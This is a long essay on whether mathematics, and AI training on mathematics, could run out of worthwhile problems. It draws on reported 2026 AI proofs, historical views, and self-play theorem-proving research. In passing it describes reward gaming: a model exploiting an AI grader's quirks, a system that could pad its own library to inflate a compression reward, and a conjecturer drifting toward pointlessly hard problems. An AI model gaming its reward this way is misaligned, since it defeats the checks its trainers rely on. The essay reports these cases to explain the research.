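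The evidence so far slightly favours the second possibility. Four other papers in the October release use the quasi-Riemann result, and others outside OpenAI built on it within days. Two Millennium problems that a model had failed to solve in August were solved by late November. But the laboratories also spent more on those problems than on ordinary ones, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from better models. The most important case, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, cannot yet be used as evidence. Until someone explains the proof, outsiders cannot tell whether it combines known methods or contains something new.

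### Why the record cannot show that the room is unlimited

Even if mathematicians had been far below what is reachable, that would not show whether the room above them is unlimited. A few hundred solved problems are compatible with a limit just above the hardest of them, a far higher limit, or no limit at all. If the problems lay close to known methods, as some claim, then AI systems have not yet needed much that is new, but there may still be new methods to find.

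The problems that remain open don't settle how much room is left either, because a better reasoner gains from an open problem only if the problem has a solution it can reach. P versus NP could be independent of ZFC, or its shortest proof could be too long for anyone to write down. In both cases, the best possible reasoner with the usual axioms would do no better on it than today's models, and we would see the same unsolved problem we see now.

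For some problems, we know how much improvement is possible. The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method for a signal of n measurements has taken about n log n steps, and many people suspected that this was the best possible. One of the October papers lowered that number so slightly that Aaronson does not expect anyone to use the new method soon. Seven weeks later, on 24 November, OpenAI proved that the best possible method in the standard model of such calculations takes about n times the square root of log n steps. Maier describes this result, which has a Lean proof, in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims…* (2026). For a million measurements, ignoring constant factors, no future reasoner can therefore improve on the 1965 method by more than a factor of about 4.5 in that model.

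## Could mathematics run out of problems worth solving?

OpenAI's November proof leaves almost nothing to gain on the Fourier transform, at least in the standard model. If enough questions were settled like this one and nobody thought of good new ones, mathematics would still have infinitely many theorems but no problems worth solving. Mathematicians worried about this long before computers existed.

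In 1781 Joseph-Louis Lagrange, one of Europe's leading mathematicians, wrote to Jean d'Alembert that mathematics was a mine that was perhaps already too deep, and that they might have to abandon it unless someone found new veins. In the translation on Quotewise's *Joseph Louis Lagrange* page, he adds that physics and chemistry now offered riches that were brighter and easier to extract. He could imagine geometry, his word for mathematics, one day having the same place in the academies that Arabic had in the universities.

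Lagrange knew mathematics as well as anyone alive, but he was wrong about the next hundred years, in which the subject grew enormously. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, quotes the philosopher Howard Stein, who called the changes of the nineteenth century a "second birth" of the subject. One of the new fields began in Lagrange's own work. In 1770 and 1771 he had studied what happens to certain expressions when one swaps the solutions of an equation, and around 1830 Évariste Galois developed the beginnings of group theory from such swaps.

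Hilbert said in *Mathematical Problems* (1900), the lecture that introduced his list of problems, that a branch of science is alive as long as it has plenty of problems, and that a lack of them foreshadows its extinction. He also observed that each age either solves the problems of the previous one or casts them aside as profitless and finds new ones. So a field can die with many of its problems unsolved if people stop caring about the answers.

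John von Neumann saw a danger in having too many unimportant problems. In his 1947 essay "The Mathematician", he argued that much of the best mathematics began with questions about the physical world. A subject that moves too far from such questions may split into many insignificant branches and become a mass of details. Von Neumann thought that people with exceptionally good taste could prevent this for a while, but that the cure was to bring in new empirical ideas.

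### Mathematics and speedrunning

Speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible, also never run out of problems. When they have nearly perfected a game, they add a new rule, such as not fully pressing the jump button in levels of *Super Mario 64*. Some put years of clever analysis into this. But in *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reports knowing of no speedrunning breakthrough that was useful in any other technical field.

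Mathematicians also make new puzzles by changing the rules of old ones, but their results often matter elsewhere. For example, the difficulty of factoring large numbers now helps keep emails private. Gwern explains the difference by selection. Mathematics resembles a programmer's standard library, a collection of ready-made code that is good if it makes other programs shorter. Mathematicians who prove something that shortens many later proofs win citations, funding and students, and other people copy their choice of topics and methods. Those who prove things nobody uses have few successors. After many generations, mathematicians have inherited a sense of which questions are promising, which they call taste, though they may not know why it works.

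Most truths would not pass this selection. The best move in a chess endgame often has no explanation except that every other move is worse, and knowing it would be useless if knights moved slightly differently. Gwern calls such truths brute facts and notes that, in a sense, almost all facts are brute facts. The bits of Chaitin's Ω are an extreme case. We lose little by not knowing brute facts, because they have no shorter description and hardly ever come up again.

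Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reports that the AI systems he has worked with already produce beautiful new ideas, so Gwern's further claim that language models do not contribute genuinely new ideas is out of date. The selection argument still holds, because it applies to theorems from any source.

The argument explains why worthwhile theorems are rare, but it doesn't show whether they run out. Prime numbers become rarer as one counts upwards, yet there are infinitely many of them. Gwern assumes that there is always more reusable mathematics to find, and the main evidence for this is that people have always found more. Individual areas do run out of worthwhile problems. One of Gwern's examples is Euclidean geometry, where there may be little left to say without an idea from outside. Elementary plane geometry is even solved in principle, because coordinates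 turn each of its statements into a statement about real numbers that Tarski's algorithm can decide.

### The ribbon of human mathematics

Barkeshli and colleagues make a similar distinction between everything that is provable in a formal system and "human mathematics", the small ribbon within it that people know or might come to care about. They look for objective ways to tell the two apart. One of their suggestions is to measure the efficiency of a theorem P:

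E(P) = m(P) / l(P)

Here l(P) is the length of the theorem's statement, and m(P) is the total length of all the statements in its simplest proof. An efficient theorem is short to quote and saves a lot of work.

Efficiency isn't enough by itself, though. The theorem that BB(5) = 47,176,870 is very short and every known proof of it is very long, but people have hardly any reason to quote it. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore also consider how many other important theorems depend on a result, and whether it connects two fields that had little to do with each other, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did.

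They doubt that human mathematics has a sharp boundary. If every whole number were either interesting or uninteresting, the smallest uninteresting number would be interesting for that reason. They conclude that interest must fade gradually. If so, mathematicians would find new problems slowly getting less interesting, rather than one day solving the last good one.

Barkeshli and colleagues expect that AI systems will always leave some directions for people to explore. Any AI system has limited computing power, while the number of provable statements grows very rapidly with the number of deductive steps. Even a system that worked a million times faster than people could reach only a small fraction of those statements.

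This argument works for provable statements, but most of those are worthless. Barkeshli and colleagues cite evidence that human mathematics grows much more slowly, at a polynomial rate. Suppose that d³ worthwhile theorems lie within d deductions of the axioms. AI systems that prove a million times as many theorems as people could then cover everything to a hundred times the depth. Worthwhile theorems would still never run out, but the unproved ones would all be far beyond anything people had reached, and perhaps beyond what they could follow.

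There may also be more than one body of mathematics worth exploring. Barkeshli and colleagues imagine two groups of mathematicians who cannot communicate with each other but who each have an oracle that knows everything provable. They ask whether the groups would end up with similar mathematics or diverge forever. If they diverged, each group would miss much that the other found worthwhile, so one group could run out of problems that interested it while worthwhile mathematics remained.

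### Do the best discoveries come first?

Interest might also fade because the most important discoveries come early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this possibility in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what would give life meaning once technology had solved all practical problems. People in such a world would still have plenty of facts to discover, but a civilisation can discover something as fundamental as natural selection only once. If it finds the deepest truths first, its later discoveries will increasingly be about details.

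How much this matters depends on how fast the value falls. Suppose the best theorem is worth 1 and the nth best is worth 1/n². Every theorem then has some value, but all of them together are worth only about 1.64, and the first ten make up 94% of that. Mathematics would have more or less run out after ten theorems, even though there would always be another to prove. If the nth best is worth 1/n instead, the total has no limit, but it grows extremely slowly. The first million theorems are worth about 14 together, and the first trillion about 28.

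Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, or even what the unit of value would be. The history of mathematics doesn't fit the idea that the best discoveries come early very well. People had been proving theorems for over two thousand years before Turing defined computation in 1936, and few older ideas are more fundamental. New abstractions often raise basic questions that nobody could have asked before. But this shows only that the best discoveries hadn't all been made by 1936, and they could still be over now or in a century.

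### Theorems that nobody understands

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought we could never run out of ideas that need clarifying. He wrote this in 2010 on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, where an undergraduate had asked what someone less gifted than Gauss or Euler could contribute. Thurston answered, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." He wrote that even Fermat's Last Theorem matters mainly because of the mathematics people developed while trying to prove it.

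If Thurston was right, mathematics will always have something worth doing, since each new generation has to understand it afresh. But then a machine could prove many theorems without adding anything of value. David Bessis, a former research mathematician, drew roughly this conclusion in *The fall of the theorem economy* in April 2026. He was partly responding to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had called mathematics a closed system with rules, like Go or chess. Bessis replied that Go and chess are finite two-player games, which have optimal strategies by a theorem Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913. Mathematics has no opponent, and mathematicians are still working out its rules.

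Bessis once wrote a preprint whose main innovation was a pair of definitions that made one of his best theorems easy to state and prove. He later used one of the definitions to settle a classical conjecture. That result made his reputation, but he considers the definitions the better work. The profession could reward solved conjectures because people usually needed new concepts to solve them. AI systems can now prove hard theorems without giving people any concepts to use, so a proof no longer shows that someone has had a good idea.

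Bessis's example was the company Math Inc's Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The proof has 200,000 lines but no clear set of definitions and lemmas for others to build on. He argues that a proof like this adds nothing to the body of mathematics, even if it is correct. He also imagined an AI laboratory announcing, within a year, a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. Seven months later, Alpöge and Claude released a Lean proof more than eight times as long.

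People can use a theorem without understanding its proof, so "nothing" is too strong. Other papers in the October release already rely on the quasi-Riemann result, using only its statement. But anyone who wants to adapt the method to a different problem has to understand the proof.

Bessis also describes how problem-solving could use up the supply of problems that existing concepts can solve. Suppose one mathematician states a problem, a second invents a concept for some other purpose, and a third notices that the concept solves the problem. Bessis uses the term "Overhang" for the stock of such connections that no one has noticed yet. People miss most of them because a typical mathematician has read less than 0.1% of the literature. Human solvers usually replenish the stock by adding new concepts and questions as they work, but a system that only collected solutions would eventually empty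 it.

Progress could plausibly slow down in this way, with a rush of solutions followed by a steady decline. But Bessis expects the Overhang to be gigantic, so the rush could last a long time. He also expects AI systems to surpass people at building concepts one day, and they could then refill the stock themselves.

### Litt's story of a stall

In August 2026 Daniel Litt gave a talk at OpenAI about a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) stresses that this is a future to avoid and that he isn't predicting it.

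Litt's story starts with the number of combinatorics papers posted each week on the preprint server arXiv, which has already risen steeply. Other fields show a similar but less dramatic rise. Litt doubts that people are reading much of this work. In the story, universities in 2027 still reward mathematicians for papers and solved conjectures, so the best career strategy is to have a model pick conjectures, attack them and check the results. An author can produce several short papers a day this way without learning anything. People also stop talking about unfinished work, because a model can reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas. Several colleagues have told Litt that they already keep quiet for this reason.

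In 2028 translating proofs into Lean takes little effort, and mathematicians repair many errors in the literature. But some formal versions differ from the English text in ways that readers don't notice, so people can trust the statements of theorems more easily than the ideas behind them. From 2029 models also build theories and make conjectures, and it is unclear who engages with this work or how anyone trains new mathematicians.

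Whether this counts as a stall depends on what makes a theorem valuable. AI systems in the later part of the story build on one another's theories, and their results may shorten many later proofs. Mathematics could be doing very well by Gwern's standard, even though it has stopped by Thurston's because human understanding is no longer growing.

Thurston's standard also changes where a more capable reasoner has room to improve. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the bandwidth of the human mind is a bottleneck. If a theorem has value only once people understand it, a system that already proves theorems faster than people can absorb them would add no value by proving them even faster, but it could still get much better at explaining them. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind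 of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had.

### Hopes for a golden age

Reactions to the events of autumn 2026 were often gloomy. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes a warning that there will be "no more math in 50 years" if mathematicians do not adapt. That warning is about the profession, and it could come true even if there were still plenty of good problems.

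The mathematician Henry Wilton, writing in Proofs and Prompts, was more worried about the open problems themselves, hundreds of which OpenAI had used up at once. He called them a resource that mathematicians have built up over decades or even centuries, and said they give the community structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress.

Aaronson disagrees that AI companies should therefore leave open problems alone. He argues that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that protecting mathematicians' careers is not a good enough reason for the public to go without the answer. When he wrote, hardly anyone had understood any of the 372 results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who did understand them could use the ideas for many kinds of new things, some of them practical.

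One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for much of her career. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly better approximate answers than a standard method gives, so doing so probably takes too long on large cases. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and its central construction bizarre, but she thinks mathematicians have a lot to learn from that construction. She also suspects that there may be a proof based on a more natural one, so mathematicians still have at least one good problem to work on here.

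Some mathematicians expect far more of this. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, think AI will soon uncover a large amount of highly interesting mathematics, which people will explore, interpret and tidy up. Terence Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech, pointed out that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing. He argued that the frontier will always expand because there are infinitely many problems and no limit to their difficulty. Tao's premises are right, but they would also be true if every problem beyond some point were a brute fact, so they are not enough to support his optimism about worthwhile problems. He also says that solving problems is only a proxy for more valuable goals.

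Others who hope for a golden age attach conditions to it. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that Ben Green, speaking at a Royal Society meeting in the autumn, saw potential for one but said that much of what mathematicians value was under threat. Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, contrasts a future in which AI strengthens a new generation of scientists with one in which independent human science loses ground. Output rises sharply at first in both, so we cannot tell from the large number of results in 2026 which future we are heading for.

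The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of progress. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts a "checklist" model, in which progress means solving the major problems on a list, with an open-ended model, in which what counts as progress depends on people's changing purposes and experience. A checklist can run out, but under the open-ended model there are problems worth solving as long as someone keeps finding new things to want from mathematics.

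### What running out would look like

One field may already have experienced some of what Lagrange feared. Xiaolei Wu told Proofs and Prompts that when he looked through the group theory results in the October release, he found they had settled almost all the major open problems in his field. The Whitehead conjecture was one of the few left open.

Whether such a field recovers depends on how many good new problems its solutions lead to. Gwern quotes the number theorist Hendrik Lenstra's advice that anyone who solves a centuries-old problem should replace it with another. Suppose each solved problem leads on average to r new ones of similar worth. If a field starts with 1,000 problems and r stays at 0.9, people can solve 1,000/(1 − 0.9) = 10,000 problems before running out. If r is 0.99, the total is 100,000, and if r is 1 or more, the problems don't run out. A faster solver reaches the end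 sooner but doesn't change the total unless it also raises r.

Nobody has measured r. A shrinking list of open problems would not show that r is below 1, since good questions take time to appear. The model behind the October release needed only hours of computing for a typical result, while mathematicians may need years to understand the solutions and see what to ask next. Counting new questions would not measure r either, because anyone can produce them by changing the rules, as speedrunners do.

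The closest thing to data on new questions comes from MathOverflow. Litt shows that the monthly number of questions there had been falling slowly for some time, as people moved to other sites, and has fallen further since the beginning of 2025. The decline would look the same whether mathematicians were running out of things to ask or putting their questions to chatbots, but Litt thinks AI is largely responsible for the recent drop. The number of answers has fallen too, and he found no increase in answers to old questions.

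Litt also reports that different groups keep solving the same problems. Three groups independently found very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture, a statement about sums of random quantities, at almost the same time, and two said that AI had found the proof. Overlaps like this could roughly show how many problems are within reach, by the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one laboratory solves 50 problems, another solves 40, and 20 are on both lists, the first has solved half of the second's problems. It has presumably also solved about half of all the problems within reach, so there would be about 100.

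The estimate works only if the laboratories choose their problems independently, and so far they have not. OpenAI reproduced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture after it was public, and Anthropic reproduced many results that OpenAI had already announced. Everyone also tries the famous problems first, which increases the overlap and makes the pool look smaller than it is.

Another sign of exhaustion would be that new theorems have fewer later uses than old ones had. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest tracking citations to measure how often people use concepts that AI systems discover. They also describe a more direct measure, which is how much a new abstraction shortens everything already in a library, minus the length of the abstraction. Suppose the same 20-line argument appears in ten proofs. Stating it once as a lemma might take 22 lines, and each proof then needs one line to cite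 it, so 200 lines become 32, a saving of 168. If the argument appeared in only one proof, the lemma would make the library three lines longer.

One could calculate this for every addition to Mathlib since the library began and see whether the savings are shrinking, but nobody seems to have published this. Even a clear decline would be hard to interpret, because a theorem's most important use sometimes comes very long after its proof. Apollonius of Perga wrote his treatise on ellipses and other conic sections around 200 BC, about 1,800 years before Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses.

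## Can AI systems keep improving by training on mathematics alone?

Some programs have learned to play Go better than any human by playing against themselves. They needed no teacher, because the rules determine who has won. In mathematics, a proof assistant can similarly check any number of attempted proofs and accept only correct ones, so a system can practise without a human marking its work. How much it can practise then depends on its computing power and its supply of suitable problems.

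This kind of practice is called reinforcement learning. The system tries a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever succeeded. If a wrong answer is marked correct, training reinforces that too. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a system trained on olympiad solutions written in ordinary prose. Checking only the final answers would have rewarded solutions with gaps, so in the later stage of training another AI model graded the whole argument. This takes more computation, and the system can learn to exploit the grader's quirks. Lean checks every step and, apart from rare bugs, accepts only valid proofs.

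Even perfect marking doesn't help a system learn if every attempt fails. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem. If it makes eight attempts, there is a more than 99% chance that they all fail and it learns nothing. It also learns little from theorems it can always prove. So it needs problems it can solve only some of the time, and these have to get harder as it improves. A program that plays Go against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Mathematics has no opponent, so problems of the right difficulty have to come from somewhere else.

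### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof got its problems from people. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal level at the 2024 olympiad. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how AlphaProof works.

AlphaProof builds a proof in Lean one tactic at a time, where a tactic is a command such as "simplify this" or "use induction on n". Lean carries out the tactic and returns a list of what is now known and what remains to be proved. A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a search program uses both to decide which lines of proof to follow. AlphaProof loses a point for each tactic, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the longest part counts towards the score. Two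 parts of ten tactics each score better than parts of two and eighteen, so AlphaProof learns to divide problems evenly.

The training had four stages:

1. The network learned to predict the next word or symbol in about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Mathlib.
3. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions, which gave about 80 million formal problems.
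4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these problems and learned from every success that Lean confirmed. This took about 80,000 TPU-days, or as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips do in 20 days.

Bad translations in the third stage did little harm. If the translator turns "every prime greater than 2 is odd" into "every prime is odd", the result is false, but disproving it is still useful practice.

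By the end of the fourth stage, AlphaProof had settled all but a fraction of the 80 million problems. It had also become much better at choosing what to try. With only 300 search steps per problem, the final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems. Earlier versions solved fewer even with far more search.

AlphaProof can also train further when given a hard problem. It generates variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on them before trying the original again. This extra training is why its olympiad solutions in 2024 took days. Hubert and colleagues tested both kinds of extra effort on past olympiad problems other than geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an American university contest.

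| Computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row represents 360,000 times as much computing as the first. On the olympiad problems, each tenfold increase added about four or five percentage points. The gains had not stopped, but at that rate the next four or five points would take 5,000 TPU-days per problem. The gains were also uneven across subjects. With the most computing, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

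AlphaProof did not learn from mathematics alone, since people wrote the text, the Mathlib proofs and the million original problems used in its training. It had also nearly used up its training set. Hubert and colleagues point out that contest problems rely on a fixed set of concepts, whereas research keeps adding new ones.

### Systems that set their own problems

A system that invents its own problems can't run out of them. One of the first modern examples was Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues introduced in 2024. It started with only axioms and no human proofs to learn from. Barkeshli and colleagues explain that one part of Minimo, a small language model trained only on the system's own work, proposes conjectures, and another part searches for proofs. Minimo measures a conjecture's difficulty by how likely the search was to find its proof, and the first part learns to propose conjectures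 that the system can only just prove. Minimo also learns from failed searches, because each intermediate result it reached is a theorem it has proved.

Barkeshli and colleagues count Minimo among the systems that show automated discovery is possible. However, it never introduces new definitions. Its conjectures also tended to get longer and more complicated rather than deeper, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026).

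*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) applied the same idea to large language models that could already do some mathematics. In the usual method, expert iteration, a model attempts a fixed list of problems, trains on its correct proofs, and repeats. Progress soon levels off because the remaining problems yield hardly any correct proofs to train on. STP adds a conjecturer, which trains on those of its earlier conjectures that the prover could barely prove. As the prover improves, the conjectures it can barely prove get harder.

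After generating 51.3 billion tokens in training, STP had proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems. The best previous result with expert iteration was 13.1%. STP solved only 8 of the 644 Putnam problems, with 3,200 attempts at each. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) called this kind of self-play a path toward open-ended learning. But Dong and Ma had already needed filters to remove inelegant, artificially complicated conjectures, and longer runs made the need for such filters clearer.

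### Hard problems that teach nothing

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for much longer than earlier work had. Their system, SGS, tries to solve a fixed set of 3,323 problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. For each problem it has not yet solved, a Conjecturer writes a related but easier one, and a Solver attempts that eight times. The Conjecturer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

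reward = (1 − s) × the Guide's score

The Guide, another copy of the starting model, scores how relevant the new problem is to the unsolved one and how simply it is stated. A problem solved in two of eight attempts would receive a reward of 0.75 times the Guide's score. The reward is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in that round.

Bailey and colleagues also ran SGS without the Guide. The Conjecturer's reward then measured only difficulty, and it learned to make problems hard in a pointless way. Over 80% of its problems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. These problems resembled the "and" theorems of Barkeshli and colleagues. The Solver had more solvable problems to practise on but solved fewer of the original ones. When the Conjecturer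 also had no access to the unsolved problems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the fixed set.

Freezing the Conjecturer prevents this drift, but the Solver then soon masters everything the Conjecturer produces. AlphaProof also uses a fixed model to write its variants, so its practice may run into the same limit. Self-play can also fail if the Solver becomes so predictable that it solves each problem either every time or never. Then s is always 1 or 0, all the rewards are zero, and the Conjecturer stops learning.

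After 200 rounds with the Guide, SGS's 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model could solve with four attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the 3,323 problems, and SGS solved almost a tenth of those.

SGS still slowed down. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to its progress and estimated that it would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems, or 65.5% without the Guide. That difference is small, since the estimates vary by about 1.1 points. The formula for the curves assumes a ceiling, so the fit can only suggest where it would be if there is one. Some of the remaining third of the problems may be impossible because the initial screening missed translation errors. The model, with 7 billion parameters, is almost certainly far smaller than those that solved famous open problems in autumn 2026, so its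 ceiling is weak evidence about theirs.

*CompassPlay* (2026), a newer system, is designed to reward usefulness more directly. It uses the same 3,323 problems and measures how practising on a new problem would change the solver's parameters. The reward is high if that change points in the same direction as the change from learning a verified proof of a related theorem. This should reduce the reward for problems that are hard but useless. But the theorems that set the direction come from the original list, so people still choose what the system is trained to get better at.

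### Can the number of provable theorems keep growing?

Chen and Li study self-play mathematically. They model all theorems as a network, linking two theorems if every prover of a certain kind succeeds on them about equally often. A prover that has learned one theorem can so usually prove its neighbours, and a conjecturer can lead it to more distant theorems by following links at random.

How fast this works depends on the shape of the network. Suppose, for simplicity, that the prover starts with one theorem and in each round adds all the neighbours of the theorems it has. If the theorems form a chain, it gains two per round and has 21 after ten rounds. If they form a branching tree where each theorem has three neighbours, it has 3,070 after ten rounds, and the number roughly doubles each round. Chen and Li prove that growth is exponential whenever the network is well connected, which roughly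 means that every finite group of theorems has many links to theorems outside it for its size.

Nobody has shown that real mathematics has this property. Even if it does, Chen and Li acknowledge that the growth could consist entirely of longer and longer arithmetic problems, so they also count the theorems within a few steps of those the prover has learned. If two provers have each learned six theorems, one with all six in the same cluster and the other with them spread over two, the second has more new theorems within reach. Chen and Li propose a conjecturer that favours this spread. It would discourage endless variations on one theme, but it could still produce theorems that are unlike all the others and of no interest.

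### The missing reward for interest

Lean can confirm that a theorem is correct, but there is no agreed automatic test for whether a theorem is interesting or a definition is good. For example, *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a loop of conjecturing and proving that rediscovered a research-level theorem, but leaves finding deeper conjectures to future work. Several groups have tried using measures that a program can compute as substitutes for how interesting a theorem is.

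One substitute is to keep theorems that are general and hard to prove again. In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) gave a system only three axioms and one rule of propositional logic, from which it discovered tens of thousands of theorems in six rounds. To choose lemmas for later rounds, the system first discarded special cases of other theorems. For instance, "If A implies B, then A implies B" is a special case of "A implies A". It then picked the remaining theorems that it was least reliable at proving again, and ended up with 38 lemmas.

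The system proved 9 of 30 textbook problems that it had not trained on. OpenAI's GPT-5 proved about 7 at its highest effort setting, and did better when given the 38 lemmas. Some of those lemmas have no obvious use, yet GPT-5 used them in proofs it had failed to find before. So this reward can select useful theorems, at least on a small scale. In richer systems it could also select brute facts, which can be very hard to prove again.

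Another substitute is to learn from human taste. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, a system that makes new definitions and conjectures by applying simple rules to old ones. A language model writes short programs that score how interesting each concept is. The system keeps and modifies the programs that help it find the most items from a list of 180 concepts and statements taken from a number theory textbook.

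In one-minute runs that started from basic arithmetic, random choices led to about 4 of these discoveries on average. The best handwritten score, which prefers concepts that take few steps to build, led to about 9, and the best evolved programs led to about 24. But in two of the three test settings, the version that saved and reused pieces of code improved quickly and then levelled off. Even the best programs scored the concept of equality too highly, which filled the library with redundant or empty statements. A more basic limit is that a concept gets no credit if it isn't in the textbook, however good it is.

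One can also reward a system for finding abstractions that shorten the library. This is sensible for a library that people wrote, but a system that writes its own library could cheat by first writing a thousand needless proofs that contain the same 20-line argument, then turning the argument into a lemma and being rewarded for saving nearly 19,000 lines. To prevent this, the choice of which proofs belong in the library has to be made independently of the reward.

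Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a task that doesn't require defining what makes mathematics interesting. A system could receive random polynomial equations and have to find whole-number solutions or prove that there are none. More unknowns and higher powers make the problems harder, and the system could do much better by discovering general methods and proving that they work. No program can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a whole-number solution, so the test can never be fully solved. It is unclear whether good ideas would keep helping with random equations, or whether most results would be facts with no deeper explanation.

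### A loop that never runs dry

Barkeshli and colleagues set ten criteria for an autonomous discoverer. The last is that when the system runs in a closed loop, adding its discoveries to its knowledge and starting again, every round should produce new discoveries, "leading to an unlimited expansion of its knowledge". A program that lists all theorems would meet this criterion if any new theorem counted as a discovery, so the criterion is demanding only in combination with the others. The system also needs to select a small number of discoveries and have independent evidence that it chose well.

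Barkeshli and colleagues had three AI models rate existing systems on each criterion. On the closed-loop criterion, Minimo got one pass and two partial passes. Graffiti, an older program that makes conjectures about networks but does not prove them, got three fails. These ratings are opinions about the systems' designs, and nobody ran the systems for longer to see what would happen.

The experiments are less encouraging. Minimo's conjectures tended to get longer, and FERMAT's library filled with redundant statements. SGS kept improving for 200 rounds, but its gains were shrinking and it needed a list of problems supplied by humans as targets. The system of Ota and colleagues comes closest to a closed loop, since its lemmas help it find more theorems, but it works in propositional logic, which has a known ceiling. The experiment was also too short to show whether discoveries would run out.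 The number of lemmas added per round fell from 20 to 0 only because the set-up fixed those numbers.

The models that solved open problems in 2026 made far more important discoveries than any of these systems, and some of their results built on others. But people chose the problems, so this was not a closed loop either.

No experiment could fully confirm the criterion, because a loop that has produced discoveries for a thousand rounds may still stop producing them in the next. A loop that keeps the same axioms can prove only theorems that the listing program would eventually reach. To prove others, it would have to add axioms. An automatic marker such as Lean can check that a theorem follows from a new axiom, but not that the axiom is true.

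## Does unlimited room in mathematics mean that intelligence has no ceiling?

A reasoner that kept getting better at mathematics forever would not necessarily keep getting more intelligent, because what most people call "intelligence" also includes learning from experience, making plans and understanding other people. Several researchers have defined intelligence precisely enough to prove whether it has a highest possible level, and the answer depends on the definition.

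### No predictor learns everything

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) studies programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each next digit, with unlimited time and memory. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right.

No program learns every sequence that a program can generate. Given any predictor, we can write a program that runs it at each step and outputs the opposite of its guess. For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence starts with 1. The predictor then guesses another 1, so the next digit is 0, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0. The pattern is simple, but the predictor gets every digit wrong. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but we can construct another sequence that defeats it in the same way.

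Generating such a sequence takes only the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is at most slightly higher than the predictor's. So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits must have a complexity of about n bits or more. A simple predictor can still learn *some* very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million coin tosses and continues with 0s forever.

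Legg also showed that a little more than n bits is enough. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits and follows one that agrees with the digits so far. Some of these programs get stuck, so the predictor needs h, the number of them that produce digits forever, to determine how many to wait for. There is such a predictor for every n, and none is the best possible. But no program much shorter than n bits can calculate h, because it would lead to a predictor that is too simple for what it can do. The stronger predictor therefore gets its extra strength from being given h, much as a program can have a Busy Beaver value stored in it.

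The sequences that require such complex predictors are also practically impossible to generate. Legg proved that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence whose first n digits a program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. But this predictor is extremely slow. If predictors have a time limit too, there is again no best one, because any predictor always gets the sequence that reverses its guesses wrong, and generating that sequence takes hardly any longer than making the guesses. More computing power then always makes it possible to learn new sequences, though not necessarily useful ones.

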